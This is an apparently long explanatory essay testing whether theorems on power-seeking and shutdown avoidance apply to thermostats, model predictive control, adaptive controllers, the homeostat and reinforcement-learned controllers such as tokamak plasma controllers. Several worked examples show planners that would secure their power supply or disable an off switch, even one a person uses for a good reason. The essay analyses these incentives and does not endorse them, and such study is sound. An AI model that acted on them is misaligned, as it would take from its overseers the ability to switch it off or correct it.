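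Suppose we measure the error in whole degrees from -2 to 2 and use the cost x². The costs of the five states are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. These numbers can be arranged in 5!/(2! × 2!) = 30 different ways, and only the original arrangement is quadratic. For example, swapping the costs of errors 0 and 2 gives 4, 1, 4, 1 and 0. With a setpoint of 20 °C, this describes someone who is happiest at 22 °C, slightly uncomfortable at 19 and 21 °C, and as unhappy at 20 °C as at 18 °C.

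A finer scale makes the mismatch much worse. In tenths of a degree there are 41 states and more than 10^43 arrangements, and still only one is quadratic. Any majority of that orbit therefore consists almost entirely of costs that an LQR designer could not enter. LQR thus fails the condition that the procedure must accept the shuffled cost, as do procedures that accept only setpoints as goals.

Turner and Tadepalli allow parameters other than rewards, so we could shuffle the numbers that an LQR procedure does accept. With a = -0.1, q = 0.35 and r = 1, the optimal gain is 0.5. Swapping q and r raises it to about 1.59. The room then returns to the setpoint faster, but the setpoint is the same for all positive q and r, so the swap cannot change the final temperature.

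An optimiser with a quadratic cost can still have a reason to avoid shutdown. If it has a button that cuts the power, pressing it lets the room drift to the outdoor temperature and stay there. Unless that temperature equals the setpoint, the error never goes away and the total cost grows without limit. The LQR law has a finite total cost, so the optimiser won't press the button. This holds for all positive weights on error and effort, not just a majority of them, and it follows from comparing costs directly, without permuting them. But it requires an optimiser that considers the button. A proportional controller with the same gain only computes the heater's output, so the result doesn't apply to it.

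### Thorstad's argument and a reply

The objection assumes that we can learn something about a particular optimal law from a fact about most shuffled costs. Thorstad points out that even an intelligent agent acts on the values it has, not on swapped ones, which counts against this assumption. Thorstad calls the problem the "motivational inertness of involution". An involution is a shuffle that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others in place.

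Thorstad extends the example of the old lady crossing the street by adding more crimes. Suppose a person values helping her at 1, robbing her at -100, blackmailing her at -150 and murdering her at -500. These four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime is the best option. This is the same ratio as in the heated room, but it doesn't mean that the person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes would raise the share of assignments that favour a crime, with little effect on how the person turned out.

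One response is that shuffling represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, which is why Tarsney treats them as random. This makes sense for a future system whose goals nobody can inspect. It makes much less sense for the person in Thorstad's example, whose upbringing we know something about, and the least sense for a regulator whose rule is printed in its manual.

A better reply, which predates Thorstad's paper, shuffles only the rewards that training has not tested. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Shuffling the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training always gives another reward function in this set. Suppose the agent is then in a new situation where it can shut down or go on to other unvisited states. If there are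 n of these that it can keep returning to, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least n times as many of the shuffled reward functions as shutting down.

This answers part of Thorstad's complaint, because every version in the count fits the agent's training. To turn the count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is a random draw from the compatible set. They call these simplifying assumptions. Thorstad would presumably reject the second for agents that are good at learning values, since they might extend what they learned sensibly to new situations. The disagreement is then about how learning generalises, which the theorems do not address.

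The reply does not apply to a fixed law. A thermostat's past behaviour also fits a set of cost functions. If the room has never been warmer than 25 °C, some of these assign a very high cost to 35 °C and others assign it the lowest cost. An agent that had learned one of these functions would act on it during a heat wave. The thermostat would leave the heater off at 35 °C whichever function we attributed to it, because its rule turns the heater on only below 20 °C.

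### Describing a thermostat as a device or an agent

A suitable cost function does let us describe a regulator as if it had a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what serves those desires. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics.

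Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this distinction into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. They start with equal odds on the two kinds of description and update them from observed behaviour with Bayes' rule. In the general version of their method, shorter descriptions of a device's rule or an agent's goal start with higher probability.

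Orseau and colleagues discuss three examples that Dennett also used. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A program that plays a game well is easier to describe as an agent. They point to the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network picks moves without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "if the temperature is below the command, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "make sure the temperature is close to the command".

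A linear regulator's fixed rule can also be described as minimising a cost, a property known as inverse optimality. For example, the rule u = -0.5x and the goal "minimise 0.35x² + u²" predict the same heating at every temperature as long as the plant stays the same, so watching the controller at work gives no evidence for one description over the other.

The descriptions of the thermostat as a device and as an agent predict different behaviour when the plant changes, for example when a cooler replaces the heater. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is too cold, whereas an agent that wanted the temperature close to the command, and knew about the replacement, would leave it off. Suppose the odds between the two descriptions start even, and each allows for a 10 percent chance of error. If the thermostat switches the cooler on at a reading below 20 °C, the odds become nine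 to one in favour of the device description. If it does so again at a second independent reading, they become 81 to one.

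## Controllers computed by optimisation or adjusting themselves while running

A thermostat will keep switching on a cooler in a cold room because it doesn't calculate the results of its actions. Many other controllers depend on such calculations, which an engineer may do once before installation or the controller may repeat at every step. Some controllers change their own settings while running, without predicting anything. The theorems are about choosing a policy according to an objective, so for each of these controllers we need to find where, if anywhere, that choice is made.

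### Optimisation before installation

An engineer computes an LQR gain by optimisation before the controller starts running, and the installed device only multiplies the error by that gain.

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller normally solves a short planning problem at every step, carries out only the first action of the plan, then takes a new measurement and plans again. This makes it easy to include limits, such as a heater's maximum output.

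For example, let x be the room's temperature minus the setpoint, and let u be the change in temperature that the controller causes in one step, between -1 and 1 °C. If the controller plans two steps ahead and dislikes error and effort equally, it chooses u₁ and u₂ to minimise

(x + u₁)² + u₁² + (x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₂²

If the room is 1 °C too cold, the best plan is to warm it by 0.6 °C and then by 0.2 °C. The controller carries out the first action, which leaves an error of 0.4 °C, and plans again. The new plan starts by warming the room by 0.24 °C instead of 0.2 °C because it extends one step further into the future than the old one.

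We can also solve this problem for every x in advance. The best first action is

u = 1 if x < -5/3

u = -0.6x if x is between -5/3 and 5/3

u = -1 if x > 5/3

A controller that stores these three lines behaves exactly like the planner without planning. Engineers call this explicit MPC. *Explicit Model Predictive Control with Quantum Encryption* (2026) states the classical result. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear limits, and under some technical conditions, the states divide into finitely many regions, and within each region the best action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. According to *Explicit Distributed MPC* (2026), solving the problem offline gives the same results as solving it at every step, and the controller then only has to find the region containing the current state and evaluate that region's formula.

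*Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) uses a search tree for this. The onboard computer tests the spacecraft's state against one boundary at each level of the tree until it reaches a formula. The tree omits the later actions of each plan, which the controller would discard, and merges regions that have the same formula. In the heated room, the complete two-step plans fall into five regions because the second action also reaches its limit when the error exceeds 3 °C, but the first action has only three formulas.

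The stored law looks like ordinary proportional control with a limited heater. Nobody could tell from reading it whether an engineer guessed the gain of 0.6 or a program computed it. But if a program computed it, the gain depends on the objective. If the objective had penalised effort four times as heavily, the gain would have been about 0.31.

### The process and the policy it selects

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the process that selects a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the selected policy. A fixed policy can therefore seek power even though nobody can retarget it.

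In the four-state room, the best policy keeps the power on for 18 of the 24 possible orderings of the rewards. If a program picks an ordering at random and prints the best policy as a table, the odds are therefore three to one that the printed policy keeps the power on. Once someone reads the table, they can see whether it does and no longer need the odds.

The program may not have to find the exact optimum. Value iteration, a standard way to compute policies, repeatedly improves its estimate of each state's value and eventually reaches an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but do not prove, that if one procedure approaches another that tends to seek power, the first will also tend to seek power after some finite number of steps.

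A stored table can be retargetable if the reward function is one of its inputs. For the four-state room, such a table needs an entry for each combination of the three temperatures and the 24 orderings of the rewards, or 72 entries. Only the state with the highest reward matters, so merging entries reduces this to 12. The table never changes and calculates nothing, but its output depends on the rewards exactly as the optimiser's does. It stays on in 18 of the 24 orderings, and the theorems apply to it. The thermostat is also fixed, but unlike the table it has no input for rewards.

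In practice, the tables used in explicit MPC have few inputs besides the state. *Reference Condensation for Model Predictive Control with Preview* (2026) describes tables that also take the setpoint as an input, so they can be retargeted like a thermostat with a dial. For a single room temperature, a table that took a whole schedule of 24 future setpoints would have 25 inputs. The paper's method condenses the schedule into one setpoint, which leaves two inputs. The work of computing the table grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a separate reward for every possible temperature would add far more inputs than a setpoint does.

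### Two definitions of an agent

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They distinguish the process that selects a policy from the policy itself by the timing of interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes the world before the policy is selected, so the selection can take the change into account, while a post-policy intervention comes too late for that. Replacing an installed thermostat's heater with a cooler is a post-policy intervention, which is why they count the thermostat as part of an agent only together with the process that created it. The same reasoning applies to a table produced by explicit MPC.

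In a discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey objected that applying the definition to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of its effects. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method relies on a division of the variables, and replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt contrasted both with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

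Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, puts the dividing line elsewhere. Foster's agent has a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running. The paper describes a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators, and reserves "agency" for the last of these. A thermostat and an explicit MPC table are fixed procedures. A controller that re-solves its planning problem at every step is a planner, but it falls short of agency in Foster's sense because engineers have to give it a model of the task beforehand.

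*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) also excludes thermostats, but does so because they compare the temperature with a threshold without weighing how much the situation matters.

These definitions can conflict for controllers that adjust themselves. Foster describes adaptive controllers as only changing the parameters of a law with a fixed structure. But some of them adapt when their actions start to have a different effect, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for.

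### Adaptive control

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs. Kim and colleagues designed an adaptive version of their parking controller for a unicycle-like vehicle whose wheels slip by an unknown amount. It improves its gains during the manoeuvre and works even if they start with the wrong sign. Its guarantee assumes that slipping weakens the effect of the wheels but never reverses it. By analogy, such a controller would cope with a worn-out heater, but the guarantee would not cover a heater that had become a cooler.

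Other adaptive controllers can deal with a reversal. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) describes a method due to the mathematician Roger Nussbaum for a plant in which nobody knows whether the actuator pushes the error up or down. In that method,

u = N(k)x, with N(k) = k sin √k

where k starts at zero or above and grows at the rate x². As k grows, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and the swings get larger. The controller therefore tries both directions with increasing force. Once it is pushing hard enough in the right direction, the error dies out, and k stops growing because x² has gone to zero.

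We can check this on the room from the discussion of LQR, where dx/dt = -0.1x + u for a heater and dx/dt = -0.1x - u for a cooler. Suppose k starts at zero, the initial error is 1 °C and the device's output is unlimited. With the cooler, N(k) has the right sign and the error shrinks immediately. With the heater, N(k) has the wrong sign at first, and the error grows to about 6.9 °C before the sign changes. The error then decays to zero, and k settles at about 15.

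If someone now replaces the heater with a cooler, even a tiny disturbance restarts the search. This time the error reaches about 29 °C before the controller finds the right direction. The method guarantees that the error eventually goes to zero, but not that the room stays habitable in the meantime.

Several controllers working together can be harder to correct. The extended version of *Distributed Adaptive Resilient Consensus Control* (2025) notes that some functions of this kind fail when the controllers' unknown signs may differ. It instead uses faster-growing functions to counteract attacks that falsify the controllers' signals.

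By the informal definition of Kenton and colleagues, Nussbaum's controller is more plausibly an agent than a thermostat is, because it reverses its actions when their effect is reversed. The power-seeking theorems still don't apply to it, because it drives the error to zero whatever the rewards are. If its setpoint is 20 °C, a reward function that favours 22 °C doesn't change its behaviour.

The controller is also a fixed law if we include k in the state, because the same x and k always lead to the same u and the rule for changing k never changes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the general point that whether a system counts as adaptive depends on our frame of reference. We can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or non-adaptive because the same input always gives the same output. This choice makes no difference to the theorems, because neither description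 adds a reward function to the inputs.

### The homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished building a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet on top, and the position of each magnet affected the others. The connections between the units stayed the same while the magnets were near the centre. When a magnet moved too far, stepping switches kept changing the connections at random until the magnets settled near the centre again. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes this as two feedback loops, a fast one that moves the magnets and a slow one that changes the fast loop's structure only when the fast loop fails.

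In one experiment, Ashby connected three units in a ring so that unit 1 moved unit 2, unit 2 moved unit 3, and unit 3 pushed unit 1 back. He then reversed the connection from unit 2 to unit 3, so that every movement reinforced itself. The switches kept stepping until they reached a setting that also reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. The two reversals cancelled out, and the ring was stable again. The machine had no model of the ring and did not calculate which connection to reverse. Each new setting differed from the last but had no tendency to be better.

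This method of search can be hazardous if one of the settings turns the controller off. Suppose a controller for the heated room has four settings. Three hold the room at 18, 20 or 22 °C, and the fourth cuts the controller's power. The controller picks a setting at random, waits for the room to settle, and picks again if the temperature is out of bounds. If only 20 °C is within bounds, each pick has a 1/4 chance of succeeding and a 1/4 chance of cutting the power, which also ends the search, so the controller ends up off half the time. Even if all three temperatures are within bounds, it ends up off a quarter of the time.

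A satisficer also chooses at random among acceptable outcomes, but it never chooses Off in these cases, because it has the outcome of each action before it acts. The homeostat can only test a setting by switching to it, and it can't recover from a setting that cuts the power.

We can retarget this controller by moving its bounds. If the bounds accept one state at a time, the controller is 2-fold retargetable from 20 °C to the other two temperatures, but it is not retargetable from Off to the three temperatures. When the bounds accept only one of the three temperatures, the controller is equally likely to end up at that temperature or in Off. When they accept only the outdoor temperature, which the room reaches after the power is cut, the controller always ends up in Off. So staying on is never more likely than shutting down, although the controller can reach three states by staying on and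 only one by shutting down.

### Planning at every step

MPC comes much closer to meeting the conditions of the theorems, because it compares the predicted results of different actions. It is used in real buildings, though not widely. *EcoNet* (Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of field trials of MPC and reinforcement learning for heating and cooling. Cost savings averaged 16 percent in the 24 home trials and 13 percent in the 80 commercial building trials. One obstacle to MPC is that it needs a reasonably accurate model of the building, which may not exist or may go out of date.

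Boik and colleagues simulate a one-room house with a different kind of planner, called the Thermostat Agent. It can set the thermostat to cool, heat or off. At each two-hour step it scores sequences of future actions by how well the predicted observations match its preferences and by how uncertain the predictions are. Its preferences favour a comfortable room but allow a lower temperature when it predicts that the room will be empty, and they also depend on the price of electricity.

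The agent's "off" action turns off the heating and cooling, not the agent itself. The input data cover the time of day, solar generation, electricity use, price, outdoor temperature, occupancy and greenhouse gas emissions, but not whether the agent is powered on. The agent plans ahead, but it cannot plan to avoid being shut down because its plans don't include that possibility.

How far ahead a planner looks also affects which outcomes it can choose among. Turner and Tadepalli consider a planner for *Montezuma's Revenge* that searches all the ways to play the next 1,000 steps and picks one that ends on the screen with the highest reward. Many more final screens are available outside the first room than inside it, partly because the player can collect more combinations of items. If the ratio of outside screens to inside screens, rounded down to a whole number, is n, the planner leaves the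 room for at least n times as many shuffled reward functions as it stays for. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead could not reach the door in those steps, so it would compare only final screens inside the room.

The eight-state environment shows the same effect. Suppose a planner at Start maximises only the reward of the state it will be in after a fixed number of steps, and every state has a different reward. In one step it can reach End or either gate, so End is best in 1/3 of the reward assignments. In two steps it can reach End, L1, L2, R1 or R2, so the share falls to 1/5.

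The controllers compare as follows:

| Controller | What people can change | What they can select by changing it | How far ahead it plans | Does its model include losing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit MPC | Setpoint, if it is an input to the table | A room temperature | Two steps in the example, all before installation | No |
| Nussbaum's controller | Setpoint | A room temperature | Not at all | It has no model |
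| Homeostat for the room | Bounds | A temperature, but with a risk of ending in Off | Not at all | It has no model |
| Boik and colleagues' Thermostat Agent | Preferences about temperature | A pattern of heating and cooling | Several two-hour steps | No |
| Planner for the four-state room | The reward of every state | Any of the four states | One step is enough | Yes |

Only the planner for the four-state room meets all the conditions for the result about avoiding shutdown. Ordinary MPC re-solves its optimisation problem at every step, so people can change its objective without rebuilding it, but that objective is usually a quadratic cost around a setpoint. Shuffling the values of such a cost among states produces objectives that the controller cannot accept, as with LQR. Replacing a stored table with a planner therefore isn't enough to make the theorems apply.

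### A planner with a thermostat's goal

A planner that doesn't meet the theorems' conditions may still have a reason to protect its power supply. Suppose we give a planner the goal we would attribute to a thermostat, with one unit of reward for every step at 20 °C and nothing otherwise. The room is at 20 °C, the discount rate is γ = 0.99, and the controller has a 0.01 probability of permanently losing power at every step.

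If the planner holds the room at 20 °C and does nothing about the power supply, the value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

where one factor of 0.99 is the discount and the other is the chance of still having power. This gives V = 1/0.0199, or about 50.

Now add an action that secures the power supply for good but lets the room go out of band for one step. The planner earns nothing during that step and one unit at every later step, which is worth

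0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99

The planner therefore secures its power supply. If the power could still fail during the step this takes, the result would be worth 98, and securing the supply would be worthwhile even if it took 34 steps out of band.

The result depends on how much the planner values the future. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing is worth about 9.17 and securing the supply is worth 9, so the planner leaves the supply alone. In general, if the probability of losing power is p per step and securing the supply takes one step, it is worth doing when

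γ > 1/(1 + √p)

For p = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.909.

A short planning horizon can have the same effect as a low γ. With γ = 0.99, a planner does better by leaving the supply alone if it adds up rewards over only 15 steps, but by securing it if it adds them up over 16. Sixteen steps take 32 hours if each step lasts two hours, as in the simulation by Boik and colleagues, and 16 minutes if each lasts a minute.

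The planner secures its power supply only if its model includes power failures and it has an action that prevents them. If the model omits failures, the planner calculates that holding the room at 20 °C is worth 100 and that securing the supply is worth 99, so it leaves the supply alone. If no available action prevents failures, it has no alternative to choose.

The calculation is also the same whether the power fails because of a loose plug or because a person switches the controller off for a good reason. A planner with this goal that could disable the switch would do so in either case, unless its designers gave it a reason not to.

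This calculation compares two plans under a single reward function. It doesn't count shuffled versions of that function, so it isn't an instance of the theorem. If the reward were for Off instead of 20 °C, securing the supply would be worth nothing. To get a result for most reward functions, we would have to compare all the outcomes available with and without a secure supply, and account for the extra step of securing the supply, which is a detour like the upgrade to the teleporter.

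A thermostat in the same room would get a value of about 50, because it holds the room at 20 °C and does nothing about the power. Adding an actuator that could secure the supply would not change this, since the thermostat's rule neither uses that actuator nor compares 50 with 99.

But we could also run the planner once, before installation, and store its output as a fixed law: "If the power supply is not secure, secure it. Otherwise, heat if below 20 °C." This law is almost as simple as the thermostat's and does no planning, yet it makes the controller protect its power supply because the planner calculated that doing so was worth 99 instead of 50. If an electrician removed all risk of power failure before the controller was switched on, but left the supply marked as not secure, the controller would still use its first step to secure it. This would be worth 99, when doing nothing would be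 worth 100.

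## Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can find a control law by trial and error, even without a model of the system being controlled. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the method with a thermostat whose target is 70 °F (about 21 °C). The program can turn the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 when the temperature is within 2 °F of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many episodes, or practice runs, it settles on a sensible rule, such as "heater on below 70 °F, off otherwise".

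An engineer could have written the same rule by hand. Lambert notes that the rule may not be optimal, because the best rule depends on how the room heats and cools. For example, if the radiators stay hot after the heater switches off, it may be better to switch it off a little early.

If training stops there, the result is a fixed law like any other, with no input for rewards. The training program does respond to rewards, and would have produced a threshold near 75 °F if the rewards had been given near that temperature instead. So the theorems might apply to training, as they might to an engineer's design work or an optimisation before installation. But a learner can compare only the outcomes that have occurred during training, whereas an optimiser for the four-state room compares every outcome.

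### Learners that miss some outcomes

Suppose a learner starts at 20 °C in the four-state room, tries some of the states, and from then on goes to whichever of them had the highest reward. The number of reward assignments in which it stays on depends on what it tried:

| States the learner has tried | Stays on | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 24 | 0 |
| 20 °C and Off | 12 | 12 |
| 20 °C, 22 °C and Off | 16 | 8 |
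| All four | 18 | 6 |

A learner that has tried only 20 °C behaves like the thermostat, because it has nothing to compare. Once it has tried Off, its choice depends on the rewards, and each extra temperature it discovers makes staying on more common. (In a real room, a learner that tried Off would need someone to switch it back on. In a simulation, the program just starts a new episode.)

Turner and Tadepalli describe the same effect in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In their example, the reward at the end of an episode is the sum of fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying. Whatever those values are, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to train a policy that leaves the first room. Swapping the values of a key and a sword therefore can't make the trained policy leave. If the player never reaches the next room during training, the rewards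 there never affect what the algorithm learns.

Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can also explore three more rooms. A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or a key, while one that leaves can also finish with a sword, or both. If all the items have different positive values and the algorithm trains a player that stays, they infer that the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes the algorithm train a player that leaves to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable from staying to leaving.

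A perfect learner would always collect both items, since both have positive values, so it would leave the room whatever those values were. It would be retargetable only vacuously, like the thermostat with respect to Off. The swap changes the outcome only for a learner that can collect either item but has not learned to collect both.

The theorems can apply even when a learner explores imperfectly. Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a simple algorithm that tries the game's five possible first actions over a fixed number of trials, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. They show that this algorithm is 4-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions. Learning which first action to take is much easier than learning to leave the room, because every action is available from the start and its reward arrives immediately.

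"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" expects Go-Explore, an algorithm that is good at finding new places and remembering how to return to them, to be more retargetable than DQN. More generally, it speculates that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them to many different outcomes. For example, if a video game rewards only its starting state, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that can finish the game will learn to go there instead.

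In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli argued that existing agents were not dangerous because they could not learn the complex sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown, even though resisting might have been optimal. A thermostat does not resist shutdown either, but further training wouldn't change that unless it produced a different rule.

### Goals that fit the training

A trained agent may also meet situations that never came up in training. To model this case, Krakovna and Kramar shuffled only the rewards of unvisited states. They call the reward functions that fit the agent's training behaviour the training-compatible goal set. The agent may have learned any of these functions, not necessarily the one its designers used.

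They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more new states. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the heated room it receives the reward for Off at every step. But it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly, by staying there or coming back. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to such a state. If the agent can get there in one step and stay, and γ = 0.9, then V is 10.

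Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5 and the other state a reward of 0.4. Shutting down is worth 5 and going to the other state is worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the agent shuts down. (Both values omit a factor of γ for the first step.) After we swap the rewards, shutting down is worth 0.4 and going to the other state is worth 50.

The swap works whenever V is greater than 1. If shutting down was optimal, its reward must have been the larger of the two, and the swap moves that reward to a state where the agent can collect it more than once. With n such states, at least n shuffled goals avoid shutdown for every one that makes it optimal. Ignoring ties, that is at least n/(n + 1) of the shuffled goals, or at least 75 percent for three states and 99 percent for 99.

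### Checking the assumptions for a trained thermostat

Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind this result and call for research on how likely they are to hold. We can check these assumptions for a thermostat that learned its rule in winter and is now in a room at 35 °C.

The power-seeking theorems assume that the agent learned a goal, meaning that it represents some outcomes as better than others. The thermostat did not learn one, because its rule ignores rewards and leaves the heater off at 35 °C. A small neural network trained for the same job would also produce some output at 35 °C, by extending the function it had fitted to lower temperatures. That output could be bad without coming from a goal.

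The result assumes that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Even if the thermostat had learned a goal, CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The agent consistently went to the end of the new levels. If we gave unrelated random rewards to all the places in those levels, most of the resulting goals would send the agent somewhere else. The agent's behaviour therefore suggests that training favours some compatible goals over others.

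The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any training state. A room at 35 °C doesn't meet this condition, because it will eventually cool to 20 °C. Suppose a controller has learned that 20 °C earns a reward of 1 per step, it can get there in five steps, and γ = 0.9. Returning is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. If no state has a reward above 1, shutting down is never better than returning, whatever the rewards of the unfamiliar states are. Breaking this assumption can therefore strengthen the case for staying on, but because of the known reward at 20 °C rather than a majority of shuffled goals.

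The discount rate has to be high enough to make V greater than 1. If the agent needs k steps to reach a state and can then stay there,

V = γ^(k - 1)/(1 - γ)

With γ = 0.9, this is greater than 1 for states up to 22 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. If a controller acts once a minute, outcomes could therefore count up to 22 minutes away in the first case and more than seven hours away in the second.

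Finally, no reward may be negative. This excludes most of the costs used in control engineering, which count as negative rewards. Suppose shutdown has a reward of -2 and a state with V = 10 has a reward of -1. Shutting down is worth -2 and staying on is worth -10. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth -1 and staying on is worth -20, so shutting down is better in both cases. Adding 3 to every reward would make them all positive, but it would also make staying on the better option. Even before the swap, shutting down would be worth 1 and staying on 20. An LQR optimiser had an incentive to avoid the off button because its costs continued after the power was cut. If shutdown ends the costs, such an optimiser may have an incentive to press the button.

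### Trained controllers for fusion plasma

Engineers have already used trained controllers on machines much harder to regulate than a room, such as tokamaks. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot electrically charged gas, for fusion energy research. Its controller must keep adjusting the currents in a set of coils to hold the plasma in the right shape and position. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues became the first to show that reinforcement learning could operate a tokamak, on a machine called TCV, according to *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026).

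Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues applied the method to DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained two neural networks together in a simulator. The actor turned sensor readings into commands, and the critic predicted future reward. The training algorithm used the critic's predictions to improve the actor. Training a controller took less than 24 hours on a small computer cluster.

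Only the actor runs on the tokamak. It has 132 inputs, a middle layer of 256 units, and 18 outputs, one for each shaping coil. It produces a new set of commands every 250 microseconds. In most of 11 test discharges, one of these controllers kept the plasma's boundary within an average of 1.2 cm of its target. An earlier controller held a plasma for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted at most one second.

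The installed actor is therefore a frozen policy, and the part of the system that estimated reward is not installed with it. Each of these controllers also learned to hold one particular shape and has no setting for choosing another. Changing the reward function after training would have no effect unless someone retrained the network.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a controller that takes the target shape as an input, described by 11 numbers. They used 120 shapes from past experiments and chose a new target at random every quarter of a second. The million training steps covered only about 4,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs of starting and target shapes, but the controller could then follow new sequences of shapes without more training. In simulation, its average error was 2 cm on a shape outside the training set, rising to about 5 cm at the most extreme shapes. It also controlled the real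 DIII-D through two changes of shape.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, went further in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. Their controller has nine outputs for coil currents and one for the gas supply. People can set targets for the plasma's current and density as well as its shape. The controller starts with a small plasma touching the inner wall and must move it to a diverted configuration, in which magnetic fields hold its edge away from the wall. It made this transition in 86 percent of 1,024 test scenarios, and in 58 percent it held the plasma there until the end of the 1.2-second episode. Adishchev and colleagues intend it for designing experiments, not for controlling the real machine, where conventional controllers can be more accurate.

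This controller had a problem much like the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The transition becomes possible only after a few hundred control steps, and a controller that never attempts it still receives a good reward for keeping the plasma against the wall. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 per step for a diverted plasma. Suppose the other rewards total 0.8 per step and γ = 0.99, the value they used. Staying against the wall forever gives a discounted return of 80, while a successful transition gives about 180. If a failed attempt ends the episode, attempting the transition has the higher expected return only when the chance of success is above 4/9. An untrained controller that nearly always fails will therefore learn not to try, unless the training algorithm makes it keep exploring.

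The trained controller also learned to accept less reward for accuracy in order to get a larger reward later. Around the transition, it stretches the plasma much faster than its targets specify, which Adishchev and colleagues argue makes the transition smoother and the plasma more stable. The network does this without planning while it runs, because training has already built the behavior into its rule.

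### Whether these controllers learned about shutdown

Training did end early if the plasma controllers performed badly enough:

| Controller | What people can set after training | What ended a training episode early |
|---|---|---|
| Subbotin and colleagues | Nothing: each controller has one target shape | Plasma more than 16 cm from its target |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Shape | Average shape error rising by more than 8 cm |
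| Adishchev and colleagues | Shape, current and density | Losing the plasma, missing a target by too much, touching the wrong part of the wall, or exceeding a limit on the coils |

A controller loses future reward when an episode ends early, because the rewards in these systems are never negative. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.8 per step, the loss is about 8. Training therefore favours controllers that avoid early endings. This resembles self-preservation, but it results from one reward function that engineers chose in order to sustain the plasma, and doesn't depend on what most reward functions favour.

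These endings also differ from a person switching the controller off, because the controller can prevent them by controlling the plasma well. At the DIII-D tokamak, the main control system can hand control of the coils to the trained network mid-discharge. The network receives magnetic measurements and coil currents and outputs coil commands, so it has no command for keeping control of the coils. Adishchev and colleagues also did not penalise their controller for reaching the 1.2-second limit, which it could not postpone.

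The discount rates would restrict the theorem of Krakovna and Kramar even if its other assumptions held. Subbotin and colleagues used γ = 0.9 with steps of one millisecond, so only outcomes within 22 milliseconds would count, which is less time than a person needs to press a button. For the EAST controller, which used γ = 0.99 and the same step length, the limit would be 459 milliseconds.

### Learning to cool a data centre from old records

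Trained controllers have also run cooling systems in data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) traces much of the recent interest to a 2016 report that a neural network's recommendations had cut Google's cooling energy by 40 percent. Lazic and colleagues later criticised that claim because others could not reproduce it.

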